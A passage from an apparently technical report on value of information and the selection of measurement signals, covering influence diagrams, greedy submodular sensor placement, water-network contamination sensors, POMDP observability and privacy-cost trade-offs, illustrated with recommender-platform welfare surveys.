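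The decision-maker must also interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose the feed team believes its survey is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 60%. It will launch after a "no harm" answer and lose 0.6 units on average, whereas without the survey it would have lost nothing. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, describes a purer case, in which the observer can't tell exactly what evidence they have. A clock hand points to one of four positions around a dial, and a distant observer can tell only that it is at its true position or one of the two neighbours. If the hand is at 1, the observer learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2, and so thinks an even number twice as likely as an odd one. Wherever the hand is, the observer thinks the wrong answer, odd or even, twice as likely as the right one. A bet on the likelier answer that wins $0.40 or loses $0.60 therefore looks attractive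 but always loses, so the observer would do better not to look.

Good's result also depends on the person maximising expected utility. In Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, which Ye discusses, a cautious person gives better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Consider two lotteries over three states with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. In those states, the first lottery pays 2, 1 and 0, and the second pays −1, 4 and 0. With the caution Ye assumes, this person prefers the first lottery but would switch to the second if they learned that the third state had not occurred. Both lotteries pay nothing in the third state, so finding out whether it has occurred before choosing amounts to picking the second lottery. The person would rather not find out, because they currently prefer the first.

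Ye's remedy is to choose in advance the plan that looks best and then follow it, even if the evidence changes one's preferences. Before sending out the survey, a launch team could write down which results would lead it to launch. This would not correct a mistaken estimate of the survey's accuracy.

### When a signal could matter at all

Designers often know roughly which variables affect which others long before they have any numbers. They can draw this knowledge as an *influence diagram*, a network with nodes for decisions, utility and other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing.

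*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories to eat to improve a user's fitness. The right number depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker. Activity would be useful to observe, and the step count is a useful stand-in. An estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count would add nothing, because the system already has the step count.

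The general test works on the diagram alone. To find out whether a signal *X* could have value:

1. Check that *X* is not an effect of the decision. Nobody can see such an effect in time to use it.
2. Mark the decision and everything else the decision-maker already sees.
3. Look for an open path from *X* to a utility node that the decision can affect. The path may run along arrows or against them.

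A marked node blocks a path through it unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that node. A path through such a node is open only if the node, or something it causes, is marked. For example, someone might be awake at two in the morning because of insomnia or a late shift. These causes may be unrelated in general, but once the system has observed that the person is awake, evidence of a late shift makes insomnia less likely.

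Earlier researchers had proved that a signal that fails this test is worthless whatever the numbers are. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, for a single decision, any signal that passes has positive value for some set of numbers, so no stricter test based only on the diagram could be correct. A signal that passes can still be worthless in a particular case, as the 60% survey is. It passes because harm affects both its answers and people's utility.

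The test can help designers avoid adding redundant signals. If a company calculates a "well-being score" from clicks and watch time with a fixed formula, the score adds no information for a recommender that already receives both. Staff may still find the score a convenient summary.

Recommenders make many decisions, and one decision may matter solely because of what it passes on to a later one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test to this case. The designer tests the arrows into decisions, deletes any that fail, and repeats this until none fail. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final diagram. A signal can have value for a decision if and only if its arrow into that decision remains.

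Suppose one part of a recommender reads a viewer's planned bedtime and writes a note for a second part, which chooses the videos and can also see the bedtime. Because the second part already has the bedtime, the arrow from the note fails the test. The bedtime seemed useful to the first part because the note might affect the choice of videos. Once the designer deletes the arrow, the note affects nothing, so the first part no longer needs the bedtime. The platform can collect the bedtime once and send it only to the second part.

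This extension applies to *soluble* diagrams, in which the best rule for each decision can be found without knowing what rules earlier decisions followed. A system that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition. Both the original test and the extension require the designer to know the causal structure, and neither can rank two signals that both pass. Everitt and colleagues add that diagrams of this kind are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, which limits their use for a platform whose users and content keep changing.

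### Whose utility to use

A signal's worth to a system depends on what counts as utility. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a recommender whose objective is clicks. Suppose its designers consider adding viewers' planned bedtimes as a policy input. Bedtimes affect how tired people are the next day, but they may not affect clicks once the system knows the time and the viewer's history. In that case no open path leads from bedtimes to clicks, so bedtimes are worth nothing to the system. If the diagram also has a utility node for how viewers feel the next day, an open path leads from bedtimes to that node, and bedtimes can be worth something.

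In the earlier example of late-night sessions, a recommender that always plays another video achieves an expected utility of 0.5. If it can observe whether a viewer has stayed longer than planned, it can suggest stopping in the 32% of sessions where this happens, and expected utility rises to 0.76. The signal is therefore worth 0.26 per session to viewers. It is worth nothing to a recommender rewarded for minutes watched, which would play another video either way.

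A company that asked only which inputs improve its current objective could therefore calculate correctly and still reject every welfare signal. To learn what a signal is worth to people, designers have to put human utility into the formula and count every decision the signal might change, including overseers' decisions. Even then, giving the signal to a system with a different objective may not help people. Good's result covers a single agent who optimises the same utility that the calculation uses, so it does not guarantee that people benefit when a system that optimises clicks learns more about them. The system might even have an incentive to influence what it measures.

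Suppose a rule automatically launches every feed change that raises watch time, and the change in the example would raise it whether or not it did harm. The change launches, and people lose 5 units on average. Survey results wouldn't alter this, because the rule depends only on watch time. If a review team instead decides by human utility and has the 80% survey, people gain 3.2 units on average. That is an improvement of 8.2 units, but 5 of them come from changing the utility that governs the decision, since the team could avoid the loss without a survey by not launching.

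The same split arises when a harmful feature is already live and the company will leave it running until somebody proves the harm. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which deals with chemical toxicity testing, uses continued exposure as its baseline in a comparable situation, where a decision-maker is too uncertain to act. Against that baseline, a test of the live feature would be worth the full 8.2. That figure is a fair estimate of what the test would achieve in such a company, but it also measures how much the company loses by requiring proof before it acts.

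A held-out measure has value only if the overseers might act on it. A company that logs night-time use but would never change the app in response gets nothing from the log, however accurate it is.

### Where the numbers come from

The formulas need a prior, a utility for each outcome and an estimate of the signal's accuracy. Public health researchers need similar inputs. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) works through a model of strokes caused by air pollution. Some of the model's priors were based on published estimates from similar places and on judgements about how relevant those estimates were. The resulting uncertainty was large, with a 95% probability that halving transport emissions would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. A platform could likewise start from the record of its past feed changes and published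 studies of similar features, though the record would look too reassuring if nobody had checked some of those changes for harm.

Putting harms and benefits on one scale is harder. Health economists often express outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are). Jackson and colleagues note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence values one at about £20,000 to £30,000 when deciding which treatments are worth funding. Platforms have no comparable convention for valuing a lonely month or a regretted evening. They could ask users how they would trade one outcome for another, but the answers would be another uncertain input.

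The results can be very sensitive to these inputs. The next table changes only the prior probability that the feed change is harmful.

| Prior probability of harm | Best choice without a signal | Value of perfect information | Value of 80% survey | Value of 60% survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Launch | 4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 20% | Either | 8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | Don't launch | 7 | 3.2 | 0 |
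| 40% | Don't launch | 6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 50% | Don't launch | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the decision is close. If the prior probability of harm is 20%, even the weak survey is worth paying for. At 5%, the platform should launch even if the better survey indicates harm. At 50%, even a "no harm" result leaves a 20% probability of harm, so launching only breaks even and the survey gains the platform nothing.

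A worse harm does not always make a signal more valuable. Suppose the prior is back at 30%, but a harmful change would lose 100 units instead of 40. The 80% survey is then worth nothing, because even a favorable result leaves a 9.7% chance of harm, which is too high for such a large loss. The platform needs a better survey or should drop the idea.

Jackson and colleagues distinguish this kind of analysis from the more usual practice of varying one input to see how far the model's estimate moves. An input can move the estimate a long way without changing the decision. They recommend calculating the *expected value of partial perfect information*, which is the most that research on one input could be worth. Suppose the 30% prior is a compromise between two views of the platform's record, one implying a 10% chance of harm and the other 50%, and that both views seem equally likely. If a review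 of past launches could show which view is right, the platform would launch if the chance of harm were 10%, for an expected gain of 5, and would not launch if it were 50%. The review would therefore be worth 2.5 units, less than the 80% survey, but an analyst might finish it in a week without bothering any users.

A signal is also worth more when the decision it informs affects more people. If utility is measured per person, Jackson and colleagues multiply a study's value by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in future, and then subtract the study's cost. This favours signals that inform one decision about everyone. A survey of a few thousand people can guide a launch that affects a hundred million, and it costs the same however many people use the app. A policy input has to be collected from every user it is meant to help, so its cost grows with its benefit.

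With one signal and two possible states, you can calculate the value by hand, but with many signals the calculation becomes hard even for a computer. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that calculating the value exactly belongs to a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even in a very simple model, where the signals are independent of one another once the true state is known.

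### Harms without a probability

The calculation is most misleading about harms that nobody has thought to include. Leaving out a harm has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so any signal about it is worth nothing in the calculation. For example, if a team has never considered whether its feed affects users' friendships, its calculation will assign no value to measuring them.

If the team can at least name the harm, it can work out how probable the harm must be to justify a survey. For example, if the 80% survey costs 1 unit, it is worth buying when the probability of harm is between about 9% and 44%. The team only has to agree on whether the true probability is likely to be in that range, not on an exact number.

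Some people prefer to state a range of probabilities when they can't justify a precise figure. If the range for the feed change runs from 10% to 50%, the survey's value could be anywhere from 0 to 4.8. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's result does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under plausible decision rules. A team that works with ranges should therefore decide beforehand how it will respond to each possible result, and check that it would still want the survey.

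The team can account for harms that nobody can name by setting aside some probability for "something else", based on how often past launches caused problems that no one had predicted. Suppose a different change looks safe and would gain 10 if harmless, but the team allows a 2% chance that it would instead cause an unforeseen harm, for a loss of 300. The team should still launch it, because its expected utility is 3.8. Suppose also that a broad check, such as asking trial users open questions about how their lives are going, would catch half of such harms and raise a false alarm about 5% of harmless changes. If the team cancels the launch whenever the check raises an alarm, expected utility rises to about 6.3, so the check is worth about 2.5. The 2% and the 300 are guesses, but leaving them out would treat the chance of unforeseen harm as zero.

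## Choosing a set of signals under a budget

A team with a limited budget has to value whole sets of signals, rather than rank the signals individually and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. The two highest-ranked signals may provide the same information, and two that look worthless separately may be enough to settle a decision when combined. Even 20 candidates form more than a million possible sets.

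Engineers call this the sensor-placement problem. They start with a list of possible sensors, the cost of each, a budget, and a function *F*(*A*) that scores how informative any set *A* of those sensors would be. They look for the highest-scoring set whose total cost is within the budget. For a platform, the possible sensors would be surveys, logs and volunteer panels. The evidence comes from buildings, roads and water pipes, but the theorems hold for any sensors that meet their assumptions.

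### Measuring information in bits

The usual score is a reduction in *entropy*, the measure of uncertainty in Shannon's theory. If *U* stands for the unknown facts and *p*(*u*) is the probability of each possibility, then

*H*(*U*) = −Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *p*(*u*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*u*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. In the feed-change example, where the change has a 30% chance of doing harm, the entropy is about 0.88 bits. The *mutual information* between the facts and a set of signals, also called the information gain, is

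*I*(*U*; *A*) = *H*(*U*) − *H*(*U* | *A*),

where the last term is the entropy that remains, on average, after seeing the signals. The 80% survey of trial users provides about 0.24 bits about harm, and the 60% survey provides about 0.02.

This score treats all bits alike, so learning whether someone exercised counts as much as learning whether they are lonely. Designers can correct for this by scoring each fact separately and giving more weight to the ones that matter most.

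A simpler rule is to add whichever signal is hardest to predict from those already chosen. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2005) compared the two approaches on temperature sensors in a research laboratory, fitting a model to five days of readings and testing it on the next two. Five sensors chosen for their information about the temperature of each area gave better predictions than 20 chosen by the simpler rule. On data from highway traffic detectors, the simpler rule gained slightly less information than picking detectors at random. A platform that used this rule would favour erratic signals, including surveys whose answers are mostly noise.

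### Greedy selection

Suppose a platform wants to know six yes-or-no facts about each volunteer's week. For simplicity, assume the facts are independent and that yes and no are equally likely, so each fact carries 1 bit of information. The platform has four candidate signals, all at the same price, and can afford two.

| Signal | Facts it reveals | Gain alone | Gain after the survey | Gain after the survey and diary |
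|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being survey | Sleep, regret, mood, loneliness | 4 | – | – |
| Phone interview | Sleep, regret, mood, loneliness | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening diary | Sleep, regret, exercise | 3 | 1 | – |
| Friendship questionnaire | Mood, loneliness, time with friends | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the signals by their separate scores would select the survey and the interview, which together reveal only four facts. *Greedy selection* instead recalculates the remaining signals' gains after each purchase. It starts with the survey, which ties with the interview. The interview would then add nothing, so the method selects the diary next, for a total of five facts. If the budget allowed a third signal, it would add the questionnaire and reach six.

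The best pair is the diary and the questionnaire, which together reveal all six facts. Greedy selection misses this pair because it starts with the survey and never revises a choice. It still reaches 83% of the best possible score, and mathematicians have proved that it never does very badly on problems of this kind.

The proof depends on diminishing returns. A score is *submodular* if a signal never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

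*F*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* ∪ {*x*}) − *F*(*B*) whenever *B* contains all of *A* and *x* is not in *B*.

Suppose the budget allows *k* signals. At each step, adding all *k* signals of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best possible one. By submodularity, the gains from adding those signals separately sum to at least the whole gap, so one of them must close at least 1/*k* of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after *k* steps no more than (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the original gap remains. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 75% of the best score with two signals, at least 65% with ten, and at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, with any number.

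Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978 for signals of equal cost and a score that starts at zero and never falls when a signal is added. Krause and Guestrin show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage for information gain unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also show that information gain is submodular if the signals are independent of one another once the hidden facts are known, as with two thermometers whose faults are unrelated.

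Exact gains can be hard to calculate, but estimates can be used instead. If every estimated gain is within ε of the true gain, the guarantee weakens by at most 2*k*ε.

Designers can often get a better guarantee after the algorithm has run. They take the score of the chosen set and add the *k* largest gains that the remaining signals would each bring. By submodularity, no set of *k* signals can beat that total. In the example, the survey and diary score 5, and the largest remaining gains are 1 and 0, so no pair can score more than 6. Even if the platform never finds the better pair, it knows that it has at least 83% of the optimum.

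### Surveys that are worthless alone

Information gain measures how much a team learns, but not whether its decisions improve. The value of information does not always have diminishing returns, so running the greedy algorithm directly on it may be unreliable.

The feed change discussed earlier gains 10 units if it is harmless and loses 40 if it is harmful. The team can buy two surveys, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. One survey alone has no value, because the platform would not launch the change after either answer. With both surveys, the possibilities are as follows.

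| Answers | Chance | Probability of harm | Expected utility of launching | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "no harm" | 30% | 16% | 2.0 | Launch |
| One of each | 48% | 30% | −5.0 | Don't launch |
| Both "harm" | 22% | 49% | −14.5 | Don't launch |

Launching makes sense when the probability of harm is below 20%, and two favourable answers lower that probability to 16%. The pair of surveys is therefore worth 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 units. A greedy search would calculate a gain of zero for each survey on its own, so it would stop without selecting either and achieve 0% of the best possible score rather than 63%.

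Krause and Guestrin prove the general point with a similar example, in which someone can label an item as one of two equally likely types or leave it unlabelled. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and no label earns nothing. A single clue that is right three-quarters of the time does not justify a guess, but two such independent clues do if they agree, so the pair is worth 6/16 on average. They explain that a decision-maker may need several observations before changing course.

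Considering surveys in pairs would solve this example but not every one. If each survey were right only 55% of the time, even two would be worthless, because it would take three favourable answers to justify a launch. Krause and Guestrin show that, unless P = NP, no fast method can reliably approximate the value of a set of signals to within any fixed factor, even when the signals are independent given the true state.

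For a short list, the team can try every set. Fifteen candidates form 32,768 sets, which a computer can check quickly if each calculation is simple. For a longer list, the team could select greedily by information gain and then calculate what the chosen set is worth to the decision. This works in the two-survey example, where each survey adds about 0.024 bits, so the algorithm would select both. But selecting by information gain can also favour a useless signal. If a change has only a 5% chance of harm, the 80% survey provides about 0.06 bits but is worth nothing, because the platform would launch whatever the survey showed.

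### Errors that surveys share

The calculation for the pair assumed that the errors in the two surveys are independent, which is doubtful if the same panel answers both. People who like to be agreeable may give favourable answers to both, and a week of bad news may make the answers to both less favourable.

Suppose that in a quarter of launches the second survey repeats the first one's answer, right or wrong, and that otherwise the two are independent. Each survey is still right 60% of the time, but the value of the pair falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the second survey repeats the first half the time, the pair is worth nothing. If it does so three-quarters of the time and the team still assumes independence, the team will launch after two favourable answers and lose 0.3 units on average, which is worse than having no surveys.

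A shared bias can also make a signal more valuable in combination than alone. Suppose the 60% survey is wrong only because something unrelated to the feed reverses its answer in 40% of launches. The team could check for this by asking the same people about an unchanged feature, which in an ideal case would reveal exactly when the survey is wrong. The check alone provides no information about harm, and the survey alone provides about 0.02 bits and is worth nothing to the decision. Together they remove all 0.88 bits of uncertainty and are worth 7 units, as much as Howard's clairvoyant.

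Here information gain is not submodular. Krause and Guestrin give an abstract version of the same problem, with two coin tosses and a third variable that indicates whether they differ. Either toss alone gives no information about the third variable, but both together determine it. In the survey example, the condition for submodularity fails because someone who knows whether the change is harmful could work out the check's result from the survey's answer.

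One fix is to include the bias among the hidden facts. The survey and the check are then independent given those facts, so the 63% guarantee holds again. However, the guarantee now covers information about harm and bias combined, and the algorithm may spend money learning about bias for its own sake. That isn't a problem in this example, because the algorithm would buy both signals.

Moderate violations of the condition may not matter much. When Krause and Guestrin added direct links between neighbouring temperature sensors to their model, selection by information gain still worked, and the error fell below 20%, which had not happened with the simpler model. But neighbouring thermometers are much better understood than survey respondents. To find out whether two questions share a bias, a platform would have to ask the same people both questions and compare their answers with a more trustworthy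 measure.

### Signals with different costs

Asking a question at the end of a video costs far less than tracking sleep for a month. When signals differ in cost, greedy selection can fail badly, whether it picks the signal that adds the most value at each step or the one that adds the most value per unit of cost.

Suppose the budget is 10 units. A sleep study costs all 10 and reveals five facts. Ten short polls cost 1 unit each, and each reveals a different fact. Plain greedy selection picks the signal with the largest gain, regardless of cost, so it picks the study and yields five facts, while the polls would have yielded ten. If there were a hundred such polls at 0.1 units each, it would still pick the study, and the same budget could have bought a hundred facts.

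The natural correction is to buy the signal with the largest gain per unit of cost. Suppose the study costs 10 and reveals ten facts, and the only other signal is a poll that costs 0.5 and reveals one fact. The poll gives two facts per unit of cost and the study gives one, so the algorithm buys the poll. The remaining budget is then too small for the study, and the algorithm ends up with one fact instead of ten.

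Running both versions and keeping the better set guarantees about 32% of the best possible score. Krause and Guestrin describe a more thorough method that restores the 63% guarantee. It starts from every affordable set of three signals, adds signals to each by gain per unit of cost, checks all the smaller sets as well, and keeps the best result. The number of calculations then grows with the fifth power of the number of candidates instead of the square, so 30 candidates require roughly 24 million calculations instead of 900. This is feasible if each calculation is quick. Both guarantees still require a submodular score and assume that the cost of a set is the sum of its signals' individual costs, which is often untrue of privacy.

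### Contamination sensors in water networks

The best-documented test of these methods concerns drinking water. If a contaminant enters a city's pipes, sensors can trigger an alarm before many people drink it. But a sensor cost more than $13,000 in 2009, and a large network has thousands of possible sites. In 2006, engineers held a competition called the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, with a test network of 129 junctions and a realistic one of 12,527.

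Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, describe one entry. They simulated contamination at every junction of the large network, starting at each five-minute interval of a day, for a total of 3.6 million events. For each event, they recorded when a sensor at each site would first detect it and how many people it would have affected by then. They scored each set of sites by the average number of people it protected, treating all events as equally likely. They also scored sets by detection time, the amount of contaminated water people drank and the share of events detected.

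The simulations took about nine days on 20 desktop computers. The greedy algorithm then ran in less than an hour because it used submodularity to avoid unnecessary updates. A site's gain can only shrink as the set grows, so an old estimate is always an upper limit on the current gain. If the most promising site still ranks first after the program updates its gain, the program doesn't need to update the others. This made the search for 20 sites about 30 times faster.

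On the small network, ten sensors cut the average number of people affected from 899.7 to 91.3. Krause and colleagues calculated that no placement of ten sensors could bring the average below 73.8. On the large network, they compared different aims for placing 20 sensors.

| Aim | Reduction in people affected | Events detected |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the most people | 83% | 34% |
| Detect the most events | 50% | 45% |
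| Balance the two | 78% (from 1,534 to 334) | 42% |

The balanced placement came close to the best result on both measures. The commonsense approach of putting sensors at the junctions with the most people did much worse, and was not significantly better than choosing sites at random. This is a concern for a platform that plans to survey its most popular features first. Popularity is a poor guide if the harm starts elsewhere or if existing signals would already catch it.

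The guarantee applies to the harm that a placement prevents, not the harm that remains. On the small network, the greedy placement prevented about 98% as much harm as the best possible placement would have, but the remaining harm might have been 24% above the minimum (91.3 against 73.8). Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to keep the remaining harm within any fixed multiple of the minimum. A company that reports having 95% of the best possible monitoring could therefore leave several times as many people exposed as necessary.

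A set of sensors with a good average score can also miss some events entirely. Detecting all 3.6 million events would have taken more than 2,000 sensors, mostly to catch events that affected very few junctions. But even among the serious events, 50 sensors placed to maximize the average score left at least one with no protection. The worst-case score is not submodular, so Krause and colleagues used a substitute that increases most when the least protected events gain protection. With this score, 23 sensors were enough to detect every event that reached at least 500 junctions, and the average score barely fell. On a platform, a set of signals chosen for the average user could similarly miss a serious harm to a small group of users.

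Protection from contamination is submodular because the model assumes that the water company acts immediately on the first detection, after which nobody drinks any more contaminated water. For any event, the protection therefore depends only on the first sensor to detect it, and a second sensor can only duplicate or slightly improve on that. The value of the two surveys about the feed change is not submodular, because one favourable survey does not persuade the team to act. The placement methods fit welfare signals best when a single report would trigger a response, such as a credible account of a child in danger, and fit poorly when the team has to accumulate weak evidence. Even for urgent reports, most companies would respond more slowly than the model assumes, though Krause and colleagues note that their method can allow for a fixed delay.

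### Systems that act over time

Sometimes the signal is fixed and the designer must choose when to measure it. Suppose a platform can ask a volunteer about their mood on only five days in a month. If each day's mood depends on the past only through the previous day's, the moods form a chain, and Krause and Guestrin give a fast algorithm that finds the best days exactly. It works because each observation splits the chain into two parts that the algorithm can handle separately. The algorithm can optimise the value of information as well as entropy, so it avoids the two-survey problem.

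Krause and Guestrin also adapted the method for light sensors in a building. A controller adjusted the lamps and blinds to suit the occupants and save energy, using three sensors that could each take up to ten readings a day. One reading a day from each sensor produced nearly as much total utility as all ten. This suggests that a platform might learn most of what it needs from occasional questions, if what it measures is as predictable as daylight. They had to use an approximate method here because finding the best schedule is intractable in general with even two connected chains, such as mood and sleep.

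These schedules are for a controller that observes a process. A recommender also changes what it will observe next, because tonight's videos affect the user's mood tomorrow. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) studies how to choose observations for such a system. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, a system moves between states by taking actions, but it receives only an observation of each state and cannot distinguish two states that produce the same observation.

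In the *optimal observability problem*, the designers know the states, the actions, the chance of each transition and a cost for each state. They also have a limit on the number of different observations and a target for expected total cost. They want to know whether they can assign observations to states so that the system meets the target.

Konsta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-by-three grid. A robot starts in a random square and has to reach the bottom right corner. If a sensor in every square tells it where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors in the right-hand column, above the goal, work just as well, because the robot can move right until it detects a sensor and then move down. If the two sensors are instead in the middle and right squares of the top row, it needs 2.75 steps on average.

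What the observations distinguish matters more than how many there are. In another of their examples, the goal is in the middle of a row of five squares and the robot starts in one of the others. If its two possible observations tell it which side of the goal it is on, it needs 1.5 moves on average to get there. If they tell it only whether the goal is one or two squares away, a robot without memory can do no better than move at random, and needs 5 moves on average. A recommender could have the same problem if a signal shows how far someone's viewing time is from the amount they want, but not whether it is too much or too little.

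Konsta and colleagues find that, for a system that has no memory and doesn't randomise, the smallest number of observations it needs to avoid losing performance equals the smallest number of different actions in any best strategy. A recommender that only chooses between playing another video and suggesting a stop would therefore need at most two observations. But those observations would have to sort every situation correctly into "play" and "stop", which is the hard part of the decision, so their number is a poor measure of what the instrumentation would cost. Konsta and colleagues also consider a more realistic version in which designers can only switch individual sensors on or off.

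In general, the optimal observability problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no computer program can answer it correctly in every case. Earlier work showed that it is undecidable whether a system with a given set of observations can meet a cost target. Konsta and colleagues convert any such question into one about choosing observations, so a program that solved the second problem would also solve the first. The difficulty arises because a system may base its actions on an unlimited history.

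Restricting the system makes the problem solvable in principle. If the system has no memory and does not randomise, the problem is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. If it may randomise but still has no memory, a program can always find the answer, though possibly very slowly. These are worst-case results, and a small problem may be easy. But recommenders and chat assistants use past interactions, so these results do not cover them exactly. In practice, designers will probably have to compare a few promising sets of signals in simulations or trials, without proof that they have found the best.

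### What placement methods take for granted

All these methods require a statistical model of how each signal relates to the hidden facts and to the other signals. The water engineers had one because they could simulate how contaminants flow through pipes. Krause and Guestrin had readings from every temperature sensor before they decided which ones to keep. A platform that has never run a loneliness survey has neither a simulator nor past readings. It could run all its candidate signals on a small panel for a few weeks, estimate how they overlap, and then choose a cheaper set for long-term use. The pilot would use part of the budget and might be too short to detect slow effects or relationships that change as the product changes.

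The methods also require a complete list of candidate signals and of the facts to be learned. As in the calculation for a single signal, a concern that nobody has listed does not affect the score. The 63% guarantee is relative to the best score possible with the given lists, so a set can score perfectly and still provide no information about a serious harm missing from those lists.

In the example with six facts, the phone interview added nothing once the platform had the well-being survey, because both revealed the same four facts. But an interviewer can also ask whether anything else has changed, and a volunteer might mention that they have stopped phoning their sister. The algorithm assigns no value to that answer, because nobody had put that fact on the list.

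## What observing people costs

Most of the placement methods assume that the cost of a set of signals is the sum of the signals' individual costs. This is reasonable for thermometers, but measuring people involves several kinds of cost, which fall on different parties, and some of them grow much faster than the number of signals.

| Cost | Who bears most of it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
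| Building and running the instrument | The company | More devices and languages, and repairs whenever the product changes |
| People's time | Users | More people asked, longer questions |
| Loss of privacy | Users and the people they mention | Finer detail, and combination with other signals |
| Legal exposure | The company | More sensitive data, and findings that show harm |
| Leaks and reuse | Users | Longer storage and wider access |

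A company's accounts include what it pays its engineers and lawyers, but not its users' time or privacy. Asking 100 million users a five-second question takes about 139,000 hours of their time and costs the company very little. Asking a random sample of 5,000 users takes about seven hours.

The longer data are kept, the more likely they are to leak. If a database has a 1% chance of leaking each year (an invented figure), a record of someone's moods has almost a 10% chance of leaking over ten years, but less than 0.1% if the company deletes it after a month. Data can also be reused without a leak. For example, an insurer or a lawyer in a divorce case could later want a mood diary that a platform collected to test its feed.

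### Putting a price on privacy

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, worked out how to include privacy in the choice of signals. They asked which facts about a user a search engine should receive when it predicts the page that the user wants. They score a set of attributes *A* by

*F*<sub>λ</sub>(*A*) = *U*(*A*) − λ*C*(*A*).

*U* is the information, in bits, that the search engine gains about the desired page once it has the query. *C* is the privacy cost, and λ sets how heavily *C* counts against *U*. The search engine would collect everything useful if λ were zero and almost nothing if λ were very large.

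The privacy cost has two parts. One adds up how sensitive people consider each attribute. The other is the risk of identification,

*I*(*A*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*(*a*) max<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y* | *a*),

where *a* is a combination of attribute values and *y* is a user. This is the chance that an adversary who sees the attributes, and guesses the likeliest person, is right.

Krause and Horvitz use bits to measure utility but think they are a poor measure of privacy. If half of all searchers are women, learning a searcher's gender removes one bit of uncertainty about who it is, however many candidates there are. The searcher is still well hidden if there were a billion candidates, but is identified if the only candidates were one man and one woman.

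The risk of identifying someone grows faster with each attribute observed. Suppose 1,024 people each have a different combination of ten yes-or-no attributes. An adversary who sees none of the attributes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing who someone is, and each attribute doubles that chance. The first five raise it to only about 3%, while the tenth alone raises it from 50% to 100%. The usefulness of the data, however, usually grows more slowly with each attribute, because attributes overlap.

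A cost that accelerates like this is *supermodular*, the reverse of submodular. Krause and Horvitz prove that identification risk is supermodular if the attributes are independent and together determine who the person is. In real search data, where those assumptions may not hold, the risk still rose slowly at first and then faster.

The score *F* can therefore fall when a search engine collects one more attribute, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not apply. But subtracting a supermodular cost from a submodular utility leaves a submodular score, and Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák had published a *local search* method for such scores in 2007. It works as follows:

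1. Start with the attribute that scores highest alone.
2. Add any attribute that raises the score by more than a tiny fraction, and repeat until none does.
3. If removing an attribute would raise the score by more than that fraction, remove it and return to step 2.
4. Once no change helps, compare the chosen set with the set of all the rejected attributes, and keep the better one.

The proof needs step 4, although the step looks odd. If no set scores below zero, the method achieves at least about a third of the best possible score. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than about 63% of that score.

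The earlier example with six yes-or-no facts shows why being able to remove a signal helps. Suppose the score is now the number of facts revealed, minus half a point per signal for the loss of privacy. Local search starts with the well-being survey, which scores 3.5. Adding the evening diary raises the score to 4, and adding the friendship questionnaire raises it to 4.5. Local search can then drop the survey, which greedy selection would have kept. This raises the score to 5 because the diary and the questionnaire together reveal everything the survey does.

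### What the search data showed

Krause and Horvitz tested the method on 247,684 queries by 9,523 users who had volunteered for a Microsoft data-sharing programme. The queries dated from December 2005 to January 2007, and at least 30 people had made each one. The 31 attributes were mostly yes-or-no facts about demographics, search habits and the topics of websites the person had visited.

To set λ, Krause and Horvitz surveyed people at Microsoft and received 1,451 responses. Respondents rated how sensitive it would be to share their location at different levels of precision, from a region down to a street address. They also said how much a search engine would have to improve before they would share information at each level of sensitivity. Krause and Horvitz counted a doubling of search performance as one bit. They then used the search logs to calculate how much each level of location detail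 raised the risk of identification, and fitted that curve to the survey answers. The best fit was a λ of about 5.12. At that value, raising the chance of identification by ten percentage points is worthwhile only if it improves prediction by about half a bit, which corresponds to a search engine about 40% faster.

With this λ, local search chose seven attributes: the person's age group, whether they searched at least once a day on average, whether it was a weekday, the type of internet domain they were using, whether they had made the same query before, whether they had visited the same site before, and whether they had ever visited a sports page. In the table, the privacy cost is the bits gained minus the score.

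| Attributes collected | Bits gained | Privacy cost, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven from local search | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Search statistics | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| All demographics | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
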